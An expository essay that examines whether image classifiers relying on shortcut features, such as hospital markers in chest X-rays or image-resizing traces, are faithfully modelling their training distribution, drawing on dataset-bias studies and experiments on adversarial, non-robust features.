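# Are shortcut features faithful models of the training distribution?

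## What the question asks

A neural network learns to classify images from pictures paired with their correct labels. Training adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs agree with the labels. It does not specify which properties of a picture the network should use, and the network often uses ones its designers did not intend. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gathers many such cases under the name "shortcuts". For example, a network may classify cows well on grass but miss them on a beach.

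In one of their cases, a network detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on X-rays from hospitals outside its training data. They say the network had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. This let it predict reasonably well "without learning much about pneumonia at all".

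Zech, Badgeley and colleagues ran the study behind this story, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). They pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2 per cent carried a pneumonia label, with X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2 per cent did. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random image with pneumonia than to a random image without it; guessing gives 0.5. The network reached 0.931 on new images from the pool and 0.815 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients by hospital alone got 0.861 on the pool, because in most pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH.

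The short version of the story leaves out two things. Zech and colleagues saw the token in the heatmaps of a separate network, which they had trained to name the hospital and which did so correctly for more than 99.9 per cent of Mount Sinai and NIH images. Even there the token was dispensable, because most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to give away its origin. Nor is it quite right that the pneumonia network learned little about pneumonia. On Mount Sinai images alone, where knowing the hospital is no help, it reached 0.805, against 0.802 for a network trained only at Mount Sinai. For NIH the figures were 0.733 and 0.750. So the pooled network seems to have used the hospital on top of whatever it could find within each hospital. (Some of what it found there may be further shortcuts, such as the type of scanner.)

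In a second experiment, which isolated the cue more cleanly, the researchers built cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They fixed the overall pneumonia rate at 5 per cent and varied only each hospital's share of the cases. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because that collection held only 39 pneumonia cases, but the network clearly relied more on the hospital when the hospital better predicted the label.

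There are two ways to read this. On the *failure reading*, the task was to detect pneumonia, but the network learned to recognize where the X-ray came from, and its high score concealed a poor model of the disease. On the *dataset reading*, the network's environment was the collection of labelled images it was trained on. In that collection, an X-ray from Mount Sinai really was about 28 times as likely to carry the pneumonia label, so a network that raises its estimate for Mount Sinai images is correct about its environment. The labels give this reading some support. The program that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted a case as positive even when the radiologist's report only raised pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two collections used. "Pneumonia" therefore meant something slightly different at the two hospitals, and any good predictor of the label would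 have to take the hospital into account.

### Terms

Much of the disagreement arises because people have different distributions in mind. The *training distribution* is the probability distribution over inputs and labels from which the training examples come. Here, it consists of X-rays and labels as Mount Sinai and NIH produce them, mixed in the proportions of the pool. The *training sample* is the finite set of examples on which the network trains, such as the images of the 70 per cent of patients whom Zech and colleagues assigned to training. A network can memorise the sample without learning the distribution. The *deployment distribution* is the distribution of cases on which the network is used, such as next year's patients in Indiana. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the training distribution and the one on which someone tests or uses the network.

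A *shortcut feature* is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training distribution but not reliably elsewhere, like the token. A *core feature* is one whose relation to the label holds across all the distributions of interest, like the clouding of the lung that a radiologist looks for. Which distributions are of interest, and so which features are core, depends on the purpose of the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with a task of sorting photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. Water in the background is a shortcut because the people who set the task care about the bird. If they had wanted to classify by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one.

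The *best predictor*, often called the Bayes-optimal predictor, is the rule that gives the true probability p(y | x) of each label y given the input x, under the training distribution. If the input were nothing but the name of the hospital, the best predictor would answer 34.2 per cent for Mount Sinai and 1.2 per cent for NIH. *Log-loss* is a score that penalises a predicted probability by the negative logarithm of what it gave the true label. Giving the true label 0.9 costs about 0.11 (with natural logarithms), and giving it 0.01 costs about 4.6. For a predictor q, the expected log-loss splits into two parts:

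E[−log q(Y | X)] = H(Y | X) + E[KL(p(· | X) ‖ q(· | X))]

H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the input is known, and no predictor can reduce it. The KL term measures how far q is from the true probabilities p. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals p, so predicting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected log-loss.

Zech and colleagues trained their networks with log-loss, also called cross-entropy. Their counts let us calculate how much knowing the hospital reduces it. A predictor that gives every patient the overall rate of 10.3 per cent has an expected log-loss of 0.331. One that uses only the hospital gets 0.224, about a third lower. These figures can't establish how much the hospital would add to a predictor that also predicts well from the lungs, or whether training finds the best predictor.

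### Three kinds of rule

Geirhos and colleagues sort the rules a network might learn by which data they work on. Overfitting rules work only on the training sample. A network that had memorised individual patients' X-rays would be following one. Shortcuts also work on new data from the same distribution but fail when the distribution shifts. The *intended* rule works both on new data from the same distribution and after a shift.

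Their example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network can solve the task by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The network learned to use location. It did well on new images with the same layout but dropped to random guessing when location no longer predicted the label.

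The pneumonia network is a case of shortcut learning. Zech and colleagues state that its weaker performance in Indiana is not overfitting in the usual sense, because all their results come from patients held out of training. Shortcuts easily go unnoticed because a network that relies on them can still score well on held-out data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that validation and test sets often contain the same correlations as the training data.

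Geirhos and colleagues make an important concession to the dataset reading when they discuss the stars and moons. They say that a network can't possibly infer the difference between the shortcut and the intended rule from the training data, and that which rule is intended is "in the eye of the beholder". The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a plain-language version of the paper by three of them, adds that location and shape are both valid solutions under that training set-up, so there is no reason to expect the network to prefer shape. If so, it's odd to say that the network got its training distribution wrong. It lacked information about what people wanted, which the training data didn't contain.

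### The argument from selection

The dataset reading matters beyond medical imaging because of an old argument that systems that survive selection should contain models of what they deal with. Selection processes such as evolution, markets and the training of a network try out many systems and keep those that perform well. The argument is that performing well means responding differently to situations that call for different responses, and that a system can do this reliably only if it contains the relevant structure of its surroundings, whether or not anyone put it there. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) gave the argument its classic form, the good regulator theorem, and concluded that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment. *Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) places the theorem in a family of results about what selection favours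 and includes machine learning among the selection processes.

Shortcuts look like a counterexample because selection seems to have produced good performance without the model. Training selects very hard for performance by repeatedly changing the parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss. Zech and colleagues stopped training when performance on a separate set of patients no longer improved. The resulting network performed well but was a poor guide to who had pneumonia in Indiana.

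The argument implies only that a network will model whatever the selection process measured its performance on. The pneumonia network's parameters were influenced entirely by the pool of X-rays, and not by any patient from Indiana, so the pool should be what the network models. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, had already complained that some datasets meant to represent the visual world "have become closed worlds unto themselves". If that is literally true, a network selected inside such a world ought to end up with a model of it.

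"It modelled the dataset" is too easy an answer, because with enough ingenuity one can redescribe any failure as success at modelling something else. By that standard, a network that memorised its sample has modelled the sample, and a stuck thermostat has modelled a room that never changes temperature. The answer can defend the argument from selection only if it could turn out to be false, and it contains three separate claims that could.

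### Three questions

*Is the cue a regularity of the training distribution or an accident of the sample?* An accident of the sample fails on fresh data from the same source. The hospital cue passes this test easily. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes spurious correlations that come from how people collected the data from those that exist in nature, like the water behind waterbirds. Chest drains are a medical example of the second kind. Doctors insert them to treat a collapsed lung, so a drain on an X-ray is good evidence of a collapsed lung in almost any hospital. A network that relies on drains is using a correlation that holds in its dataset and in hospitals generally, but this doesn't help with an emergency patient who has just arrived and has no drain yet.

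The question is harder even to pose for large general-purpose models. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 80.89 on image-based questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 67.56 when the testers removed the images. The text evidently contains much of the information needed to answer. We cannot tell from the two scores whether the model exploited a quirk of such questions or made sound inferences from the patient's history, and outsiders cannot draw fresh examples from OpenAI's training distribution.

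*Do the network's outputs match that distribution?* A network can give a real cue too much or too little weight. The AUC doesn't measure this match, because it depends only on the ranking of the patients and would stay the same if every probability were halved. Calibration is a better check. A network is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it assigns probability p, a fraction p are positive. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) checks the calibration of simple linear classifiers trained on the internal activations of MedCLIP, a medical model trained on X-rays and the text of reports. For enlarged hearts in a Spanish collection, with nearly the same disease rate in the training and test images, the AUC was high, at 0.905, but the probabilities were overconfident. This is evidence against a match, although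 only the linear classifiers could adapt to the collection, which limited how close the match could be. Calibration is also a weak requirement, because a rule that gives every patient the overall disease rate is perfectly calibrated on the pool but has learned almost nothing about it. The best predictor must give the right probability for each input.

The same question applies to an experiment in *RoentMod* (2025), in which a generative model added a single finding, such as fluid in the lungs, to X-rays that had none. Every diagnostic model tested then changed its probabilities for other, seemingly unrelated conditions, such as hernia. *RoentMod* interprets this as a likely sign of shortcut learning, which it may be. But conditions occur together in sick people, and if two findings are correlated in the training data, the best predictor may also raise its estimate of one when the other is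 present. To tell whether the models were wrong about their training data, one would have to compare the size of the change with the correlation in that data.

*Does matching the distribution count as having a model?* A network could match the best predictor's outputs on every X-ray, but so could a large enough lookup table, and people disagree about whether to call that a model. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *being* a model, which means behaving like a simplified copy of its subject, from *having* one, which means having internal states that an observer can consistently interpret as beliefs about the subject. It proves that every good regulator has a model, but allows that the model may be trivial. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses a much stricter definition, in which a world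 model must predict, within a bounded error, what the environment will do next after each action an agent could take. Even a perfect match to the X-ray collection doesn't guarantee that, because the collection contains no record of what happens when a technician moves a token from one patient to another.

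## The case that shortcuts are real regularities and the learner is right about them

The simplest defence of a network that relies on a shortcut is that the shortcut works on fresh data from the training distribution, which noise can't do. The log-loss also has no term for which features the designers intended the network to use, so a metal token in a chest X-ray counts as much as a clouded lung if both lower the loss by the same amount.

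*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* formally defines a shortcut in a way that fits this defence well. The definition starts with a task, which maps input features to a target, and a subset of those features that count as relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A correlation between the target and any other input feature is spurious, however strong, and a shortcut is a model's reliance on such a correlation. So even complete knowledge of the training distribution wouldn't reveal which correlations are spurious.

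Statisticians have a definition that doesn't depend on purpose: a correlation is spurious when it isn't causal. Machine-learning researchers rarely use it. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, coded 65 papers in the first round of a literature survey and found very few that relied on causal definitions. They report that researchers instead object to a cue because it is irrelevant to the task, doesn't generalise to unseen data, isn't one a person would use, or causes harm when used. Irrelevance, unlikeness to people and harm are objections about use. Failure to generalise also depends on use, because someone has to decide which unseen data matter. The hospital cue in the pneumonia study generalises to unseen patients at the same hospitals but fails at other hospitals, so it is only a problem if the model is meant to work there too.

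The causal definition doesn't imply that the network is wrong either. In an example from Bell and Wang, the moon's phase drives both the tidal range and the brightness of the night. The correlation between range and brightness is therefore spurious in the statistician's sense, yet you could predict the tide fairly well from the brightness. A predictor that did this would be right about how the two go together, and would be wrong only if it were used to predict how the tide changes when the harbour switches on its floodlights.

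This defense of the network is limited, because infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, as Bell and Wang also point out. If every cow in the data stands on grass and every camel on sand, a network that classifies by the animal fits the data exactly as well as one that classifies by the ground. The training distribution also doesn't determine the right answer for a cow on sand. The true probability p(y | x) is undefined there, because its denominator, the probability of the picture x, is zero. Real datasets often contain a few such pictures, and then a right answer exists. If a network gets it wrong because it uses a cue the best predictor would ignore, the dataset doesn't justify the error.

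### Where the regularities come from

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* defines two kinds of spurious correlation relative to a ground-truth distribution of observations, which nobody can sample directly. People collect data from a distorted version of it, and a dataset is a finite set of examples from that version. A *world-induced* correlation, like the one between waterbirds and water, already exists in the ground truth. A *sampling-induced* correlation comes from the distortion. For example, if a photographer's signature appears on a collection's photos of waterbirds and never on its photos of landbirds, the signature predicts the label in that collection but has nothing to do with birds in general.

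A "sampling-induced" correlation is a property of the distorted distribution, although the name could suggest an accident of the training sample. The definition assumes that drawing examples from the distorted distribution adds no further error, so the signature would still indicate waterbirds in any number of new pictures from the same source. The distorted distribution is the training distribution, so both sorts of correlation belong to it, and a network that uses either is right about it.

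When a correlation comes from the world, it's hard to see why anyone would say that a network relying on it learned the wrong environment. Waterbirds spend their time near water, so the same link between bird and background would appear in photographs taken elsewhere. A network that relies on the background will misclassify a landbird in front of a lake, but such pictures are uncommon because landbirds don't often appear there. A test with as many landbirds over water as over land is therefore a distribution shift away from the world as well as from the dataset. There may be excellent reasons to run that test, for instance if the user cares most about birds that have strayed. The complaint is then that the network doesn't meet the user's needs, which is compatible with its having learned correctly where birds live.

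Sampling-induced correlations have causes too, because collecting data is itself a causal process. A photographer who likes ducks signs her pictures, a technician lays a token on a patient, and an annotator labels a possible pneumonia as pneumonia. These people and their habits are as much part of the world as the ducks are. *Navigating Shortcuts* treats such correlations as generally spurious because they don't reflect causal relationships, and attributes them to errors in data collection, above all selection bias. But it is unclear what the undistorted distribution of chest X-rays would be, since every X-ray requires a machine, an operator and a doctor's reason for ordering it. The line between world and sampling depends on which population is taken as the ground truth, and for hospital images there may be no neutral choice.

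The remaining difference is how far each correlation holds beyond the dataset. Waterbirds will be near water next year whoever takes the pictures, but the signature stops predicting anything when the photographer retires. Many datasets, though, will never gain another image, and the only new data are the images their makers held back. Some sampling-induced correlations are also deliberate. An attacker may plant one in a dataset to control the networks that other people train on it, and a model's owner may plant one as a watermark. Both uses depend on the network correctly learning a correlation that is in the data.

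### Naming the dataset

If collecting images leaves traces in them, a network should be able to tell which dataset an image came from. Torralba and Efros proposed this test in 2011 as a game called "Name That Dataset". Liu and He (2024) repeated it in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* with much larger datasets, whose builders had hoped to cover the visual world more evenly. They trained a network on a million images each from YFCC (Flickr photographs), CC (captioned images from across the internet) and DataComp (captioned images from a public web crawl). The network correctly identified the source of individual images it hadn't seen 84.7 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing.

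The task is unusual because it has no shortcuts. The label is the dataset, so a compression trace or a habit of framing is a perfectly proper thing to go by, although the same trace would be a shortcut in a classifier of cows. The result also sets a minimum on how much the collections differ. If p₁(x), p₂(x) and p₃(x) are the probabilities of an image x in each collection, and the test draws equally on all three, then the best possible accuracy is

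(1/3) Σₓ max(p₁(x), p₂(x), p₃(x))

The best possible predictor's accuracy is one third if the distributions are identical and 100 per cent if they never overlap. No network can beat that predictor, so its accuracy on these collections must be around 85 per cent or more.

To check that the network wasn't memorising, Liu and He split YFCC at random into three fake datasets and trained a network to tell them apart. With 1,000 images in each, it memorised the training images but scored about 33 per cent on held-out images, which is chance, because the datasets had no systematic differences. With the real datasets, accuracy on held-out images rose as they added training images. The cues also seem to be easier for networks to use than for people. A tiny network with 7,000 parameters reached 72.4 per cent, while twenty people with a background in machine learning averaged 45.4 per cent, even with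 unlimited time to browse the labelled images.

It was less clear what the network had found. Liu and He blurred the images, added noise or altered the colours, and accuracy stayed between 75 and 81 per cent, which they took as evidence that the network used more than low-level traces. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, replaced each image with some extract of it before training. Accuracy was 82.0 per cent with whole images (they trained for less time than Liu and He), 73.2 with only the outlines of objects and 63.8 with one-sentence captions. So the collections differ in what the pictures show. For example, YFCC has more outdoor scenes and DataComp more digital graphics. But a single average colour per image still gave 48.5 per cent, partly because YFCC's pictures are darker.

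Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, trace most of the accuracy to image resizing. The collections differ in the original size of their images, and resizing them all to the same dimensions leaves slight distortions that depend on the original size. They generated meaningless textures at 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, and gave them to three networks trained on the real images. The networks assigned between 75 and 83 per cent of the textures to DataComp. Shrinking every image to 112 pixels a side before enlarging it to the usual 224, which blurs these distortions, cut accuracy from about 85 per cent to about 70 per cent.

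They then grouped the images by content with DINOv2, a network that learned without labels to give similar outputs for differently cropped and coloured versions of the same picture. They conclude that the differences in content are small, because the groups matched the datasets only 47 per cent of the time. That seems too strong, since grouping finds the main divisions among the pictures, such as people against landscapes, and two collections can contain both in quite different proportions without falling into separate groups. The source can also be identified nearly two times in three from captions alone, which contain no pixels. Probably the collections differ in content, and the resizing traces make them considerably easier to tell apart.

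On the dataset reading, it hardly matters how much of a classifier's accuracy comes from content and how much from incidental features. Saleknia and Sabokrou write an image as a pair (s, n), where s is its content and n is everything incidental, and they note that the best classifier would use both. They reasonably want to measure differences in s alone, but a network that ignored n would be worse at identifying which dataset an image came from.

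Medical collections are even easier to tell apart. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, took 100,000 frontal chest X-rays from each of four public collections, three American and one Spanish, and converted them to the same file format and size. They cropped the images to the lungs and blacked out the upper corners, where tokens and other markings usually appear. A network still identified the collection 99.3 per cent of the time. Its accuracy was 99.0 per cent when the images showed only the heart, lungs and adjoining vessels, and 88.6 per cent when they showed only the outlines of the organs, drawn by a segmentation program. Traces of resizing may have contributed to the higher figures, since the Spanish images were originally smaller, but they are very unlikely to survive in the outlines. The outlines could reflect different patients or different positioning,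 or the segmentation program may respond differently to each hospital's images. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also reports near-perfect identification of the same four sources, and links these institution-specific patterns to poorer performance on outside data.

A network that can be trained to identify the hospital won't necessarily use that information when trained to detect disease. Showing that it does requires an experiment like the one by Zech and colleagues, in which reliance on the hospital grew as the hospital became a better predictor of the label.

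### Artefacts

A resizing trace is systematic and predictive, but it is in neither the photographed scene nor the original file. The philosopher Buckner (2020) argues in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that such patterns need a category of their own. He discusses images that have been altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network misclassifies them. Researchers at first blamed noise in the training data. Experiments by Ilyas and colleagues then suggested that the features involved predict the labels of natural images, which gave researchers a reason to call them signal. Buckner proposes instead that some of them are *artefacts*, patterns that come from the interaction between an instrument and the thing it records, and that can carry information about the thing without being properties of it.

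A lens flare, for instance, indicates where the light sources in a scene are and how bright they are, but most of its visible qualities depend as much on the lens as on the lights. Buckner gives a stranger example from a stay in Germany, where sunlight flickering through the trees of a forest on one cycling route reliably set off a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. This happened nowhere else during that stay, so the aura was a perfect sign of being in that forest on a sunny day, even though it wasn't a feature of the forest. A case from signal processing is closer to what networks do. When a finite number of smooth waves are added together to approximate a signal that jumps suddenly, the sum overshoots at the jump. The overshoot shows very well where the jump is but exaggerates how high the signal goes.

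Buckner thinks that deciding whether to trust or discard such a pattern requires knowing how it arises and what one wants it for. Early image generators produced faint checkerboard patterns, which researchers traced to the step size of one operation and could then reduce. Buckner wants researchers to do the same for the features that classifiers use, by cataloguing the types and the design choices that produce each. When nobody knows a feature's origin, one can train many different networks on the same data and give more credence to the features they all find. One can also intervene to see whether a pattern belongs to the thing observed. Medication might stop the aura without changing the forest, which is good evidence that the aura was never part of the forest. Buckner does not strictly require intervention, since some sciences manage with weaker tests.

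These checks can disagree, as the resizing traces show. Comparing networks would not have identified the traces as artefacts. Liu and He tried five architectures, all of which did well, and Saleknia and Sabokrou tried three, which made very similar mistakes. But within each study the networks received images prepared in the same way, so their agreement couldn't expose anything that the preparation had added. Buckner anticipates this difficulty, noting that one doesn't know what to vary without some idea of what produces an artefact. Researchers found the traces only by intervening, which they did by changing the resizing step and using a set of textures with no content.

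Discarding every feature that people can't perceive would also be a mistake. Some birds have a fourth type of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that most people can't, and these may matter a great deal to the bird's mate. Likewise, a feature that only a network can detect might matter. What counts as an artefact also depends on the purpose, so lens flares that a film director adds for effect are part of the picture.

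A network can be right to predict the label from a cue that is an artefact. The training distribution is a distribution over the inputs the network receives, which are arrays of numbers after resizing, and the traces are in those arrays. Even a pattern that arises inside the network is a function of its input, so if it predicts the label on fresh data, the data contain that relationship. The cue's origin matters when we ask what the network is right *about*. The aura was a reliable sign of which forest Buckner was in, but it was worthless as a description of the trees. Likewise, a network that correctly associates a resizing trace with a label may have learned a fact about web crawlers and image software.

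### Fit without rules

*Direct-fit to nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020) proposes a "direct-fit" view of learning in both brains and artificial networks. On this view, shortcut learning is roughly what we should expect from any learner with many adjustable parameters and a lot of data. Such a learner adjusts its parameters to fit a dense sample, without searching for the rule that generated it, and handles a new case by interpolating between similar cases in the sample. This can work as well as knowing the rule within the range of the sample, but it usually fails outside that range.

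In their demonstration, they trained a network with about 180,600 adjustable weights on 10,000 points from a sine wave, all with x between −5 and 5, and tested it on new points between −15 and 15. Its predictions were as good as the sine function's between −5 and 5, but poor outside that range. A second network, trained to continue waves with frequencies between 2.5 and 4.5 cycles per second, worked at 3 and 4, which they had left out of its training, but not at 1, 2, 5 or 6.

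This does not prove that the first network failed to understand its data. Hasson and colleagues' next experiment is perhaps the best support for the dataset reading. They kept the sine wave in the middle but made the curve follow a random walk, which has no formula, on either side. They retrained the same network on 30,000 points from the whole stretch, and it predicted new points accurately throughout. A learner that had concluded from the middle section that the whole curve was a sine wave would have been badly wrong at the edges. The original points did not favour one continuation over the other, just as the pictures of stars and moons did not favour shape over location.

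Hasson and colleagues compare training to natural selection, which fits organisms to a niche without any understanding of why the niche is as it is. If an organism dies after being moved elsewhere, that isn't evidence that it was badly adapted to its original niche. Liu and He's results look much like this kind of adaptation. They trained networks on one collection at a time to recognise altered versions of the same image, without labels, and measured each network's loss on every collection. On each of six collections, the network trained on that collection had the lowest loss. The YFCC network, for example, had a loss of 1.76 on YFCC and 2.67 on DataComp. A network trained on equal parts of all six, with the same total number of images, had the lowest average loss (1.87) but did worse than the specialist on every collection. Hasson and colleagues would also recommend a wider sample, since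 it brings cases that were outside the training range inside it. Their view also implies that a network may fit poorly even by the dataset's own standard where examples are rare, such as cows on beaches, because interpolation needs dense data. The niche comparison hides this weakness.

The direct-fit view grants that the network fits its dataset. Hasson and colleagues also call such networks models in the statistician's sense, speaking of "direct-fit models" and citing Conant and Ashby when they call the brain a modelling organ. But they deny that a network of this kind models the process that generated its data, and they call it only "weakly representational". If someone found something resembling a sine function inside the first network, they say, it would be there because the experimenters had put a sine wave into the data, and the network wouldn't be using it as a rule to extrapolate.

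The point about where the sine came from is weak, since every learned representation gets its content from data, including those in a physicist's head. The point about extrapolation is stronger. A system that had the rule would continue the wave at x = 10, and the network doesn't. But this test needs points outside the training range, and anyone who holds that the dataset was the network's whole environment has already excluded them. For the pneumonia network, the process behind the data includes two hospitals, their patients, their technicians and the people who wrote the labelling programs. To model that process, the network would need to represent these parts internally and use them to predict how the labels would change if one of them changed. To fit the data, it needs only the association between how an image looks and the rate of pneumonia labels. A network that learned only this association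 would score the same on held-out images from the same pool as one that modelled the process.

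## The mislabelled-image experiments and the dispute over them

People can see a hospital's metal token or a grassy background once someone points it out. *Adversarial examples*, the subtly altered images that Buckner discusses, are a harder case for the dataset reading. A network may correctly label a photograph as a dog, then label it a ship after each pixel changes by about one per cent, though no fact about dogs or ships seems to justify the new label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that many of these alterations work because they change patterns that do predict the labels of ordinary photographs.

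### Useful but not robust

For Ilyas and colleagues a *feature* is any function f that turns an input x into a number, shifted and scaled so that its average over the distribution is 0 and its variance is 1. Take a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over the distribution. In words, the number tends to be positive for one label and negative for the other. The feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if

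E[inf_{δ ∈ Δ(x)} y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

Here Δ(x) is the set of changes an adversary may make to x, and inf corresponds to the most harmful one. The feature must still point to the right label on average after the most harmful allowed change to every input. A *useful, non-robust feature* is useful but fails this condition for every γ ≥ 0. Human eyesight affects only the choice of Δ, which researchers keep small enough that people don't notice the changes.

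A toy example with made-up numbers shows how such a feature can belong to the data. Suppose each input consists of two numbers, a and b, and its label y is equally likely to be 1 or −1. For a given label, a has mean y and standard deviation 1, while b has mean 0.1y and standard deviation 0.05. Then b is the better cue. Used alone, it identifies the label 97.7 per cent of the time, against 84.1 per cent for a, and after scaling its usefulness is 0.89, against 0.71 for a. If an adversary can change the input by up to 0.2, the usefulness of a drops to 0.57 and that of b drops to −0.89, because 0.2 is enough to move b from one label's mean to the other's.

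The best predictor uses both numbers and is right 98.7 per cent of the time. For a typical positive input, with a = 1 and b = 0.1, it gives +1 a probability above 99.99 per cent. If the adversary changes b to −0.1, that probability falls to about 0.25 per cent. The altered input is misleading because it came from the adversary. The predictor's probabilities are still correct for the distribution, where 99.75 per cent of inputs with a = 1 and b = −0.1 have the label −1.

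Ilyas and colleagues analyse a general version of this case, in which the inputs for each label form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud. Ordinary maximum-likelihood training recovers the true averages and the true covariance matrix Σ\*, which records how much the inputs vary in each direction. All of its vulnerability therefore comes from the data. Training against an adversary also recovers the averages, but it replaces the covariance (in a slightly relaxed version of the problem) with

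Σ_r = ½Σ\* + (1/λ)I + √((1/λ)Σ\* + ¼Σ\*²)

where I is the identity matrix and λ shrinks as the adversary gets stronger. With λ = 100, the variance of a in the toy case comes out 2 per cent too large and the variance of b comes out 6.6 times too large. The resulting rule keeps its answer when the adversary moves b from 0.1 to −0.1 in the typical input, but its accuracy on ordinary inputs is only 93.9 per cent. It is robust because it is wrong about how much b varies.

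Real networks show a similar trade-off. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, an ordinary network correctly classified 95.3 per cent of the unaltered test images and none of the attacked ones. A network that Ilyas and colleagues trained against such attacks got 90.8 and 70.9 per cent right, respectively. The data don't always make this trade-off inevitable, though. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a distribution for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust rule exists, but ordinary training finds an accurate rule that an adversary can easily fool.

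### Training on images with the wrong label

A toy distribution can't settle whether photographs contain useful, non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on photographs as follows.

1. They trained an ordinary classifier, the *source network*, on the original images and labels.
2. For each training image they chose a target class. In the *random-target* version they drew it at random. In the *fixed-target* version they took the next class on the list, so that every cat got the target "deer" and every deer got the target "dog".
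3. They altered the image in 100 small steps, each of which made the source network more inclined to give the target class. For CIFAR-10 they limited the total change to 0.5, measured as the square root of the summed squares of the changes to 3,072 pixel values that run from 0 to 1. Spread evenly, that is a change of about 0.009 in each value.
4. They threw away the true label and gave the altered image the target class as its label.
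5. They trained a *new network* from scratch on the altered images and their new labels, and tested it on the original test images with their true labels.

They did this for CIFAR-10 and for Restricted ImageNet, which sorts part of the larger ImageNet collection into nine groups such as dogs, birds and insects. The new networks' accuracy on the original test images was:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
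|---|---|---|
| Original images, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed target class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the random-target version, the training labels look random to a person because the visible content of an image does not predict its label. The new network still classified 63.3 per cent of ordinary, unaltered CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, where guessing gives 10 per cent. So whatever the new network learned from the alterations towards "deer" must also occur in ordinary photographs of deer, and more often than in photographs of other things. If the alterations had only exploited quirks of the source network, the new network would have learned nothing about deer from them. Memorising can't explain the result either, since neither network had trained on the test images. On CIFAR-10.1, a separately built test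 set that differs slightly from the original, the networks reached 55 per cent (random target) and 44 per cent (fixed target).

The fixed-target version is the harder test because the visible content now perfectly predicts the wrong label. Every training image labelled "deer", for example, shows a cat. A network that learned this rule would fit the whole training set but get every ordinary test image wrong. In a test photograph of a deer, the visible animal points to "dog" and only the faint pattern points to "deer". The new network gave the true class 43.7 per cent of the time and the class implied by the visible rule 16.2 per cent of the time. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues built the same kind of training set using a source network trained to resist attacks, so that such small changes seldom shifted its answers. The network trained on that set gave the true class 5.8 per cent of the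 time and the class implied by the visible rule 65.5 per cent of the time. So the visible rule was easy enough to learn when no faint pattern competed with it.

The CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret than the Restricted ImageNet ones. Dogs account for 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories in Restricted ImageNet, so unless the groups were balanced, a network that always answered "dog" would score about 58 per cent. The network could not have learned to do this from the fixed-target labels, because only insects were labelled "dog", but its overall score still depends heavily on how it classifies images of dogs.

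Usefulness is also an average over images, so a useful feature can indicate the wrong class on some of them. *Natural Jammers* (2026) documents non-robust features that mislead ordinary networks on unaltered photographs, and attributes this to the interaction between standard training and the structure of natural images. Such errors alone aren't evidence against the dataset reading, since even the best predictor makes some. They would be if the network gave these features more weight than their power to predict labels in the training distribution justified.

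### Copying, leakage and bugs

The journal *Distill* published a set of comments on the paper, with replies, in August 2019. In one comment, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) suggested that the new network was simply copying the source network. Each altered image carries the label the source network gives it, so training on enough of these images might reproduce the source network's behaviour even though the labels look absurd.

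*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) largely accepts this description but denies that it is a rival explanation. The effect appears even when the new network has a different architecture, so the new network can't simply be copying the source network's parameters. It learns features from the source network, and these help on real photographs only if they predict real labels. This seems right. The source network passes on facts about the original photographs, and if it carried no such facts, copying it would not help the new network on the test.

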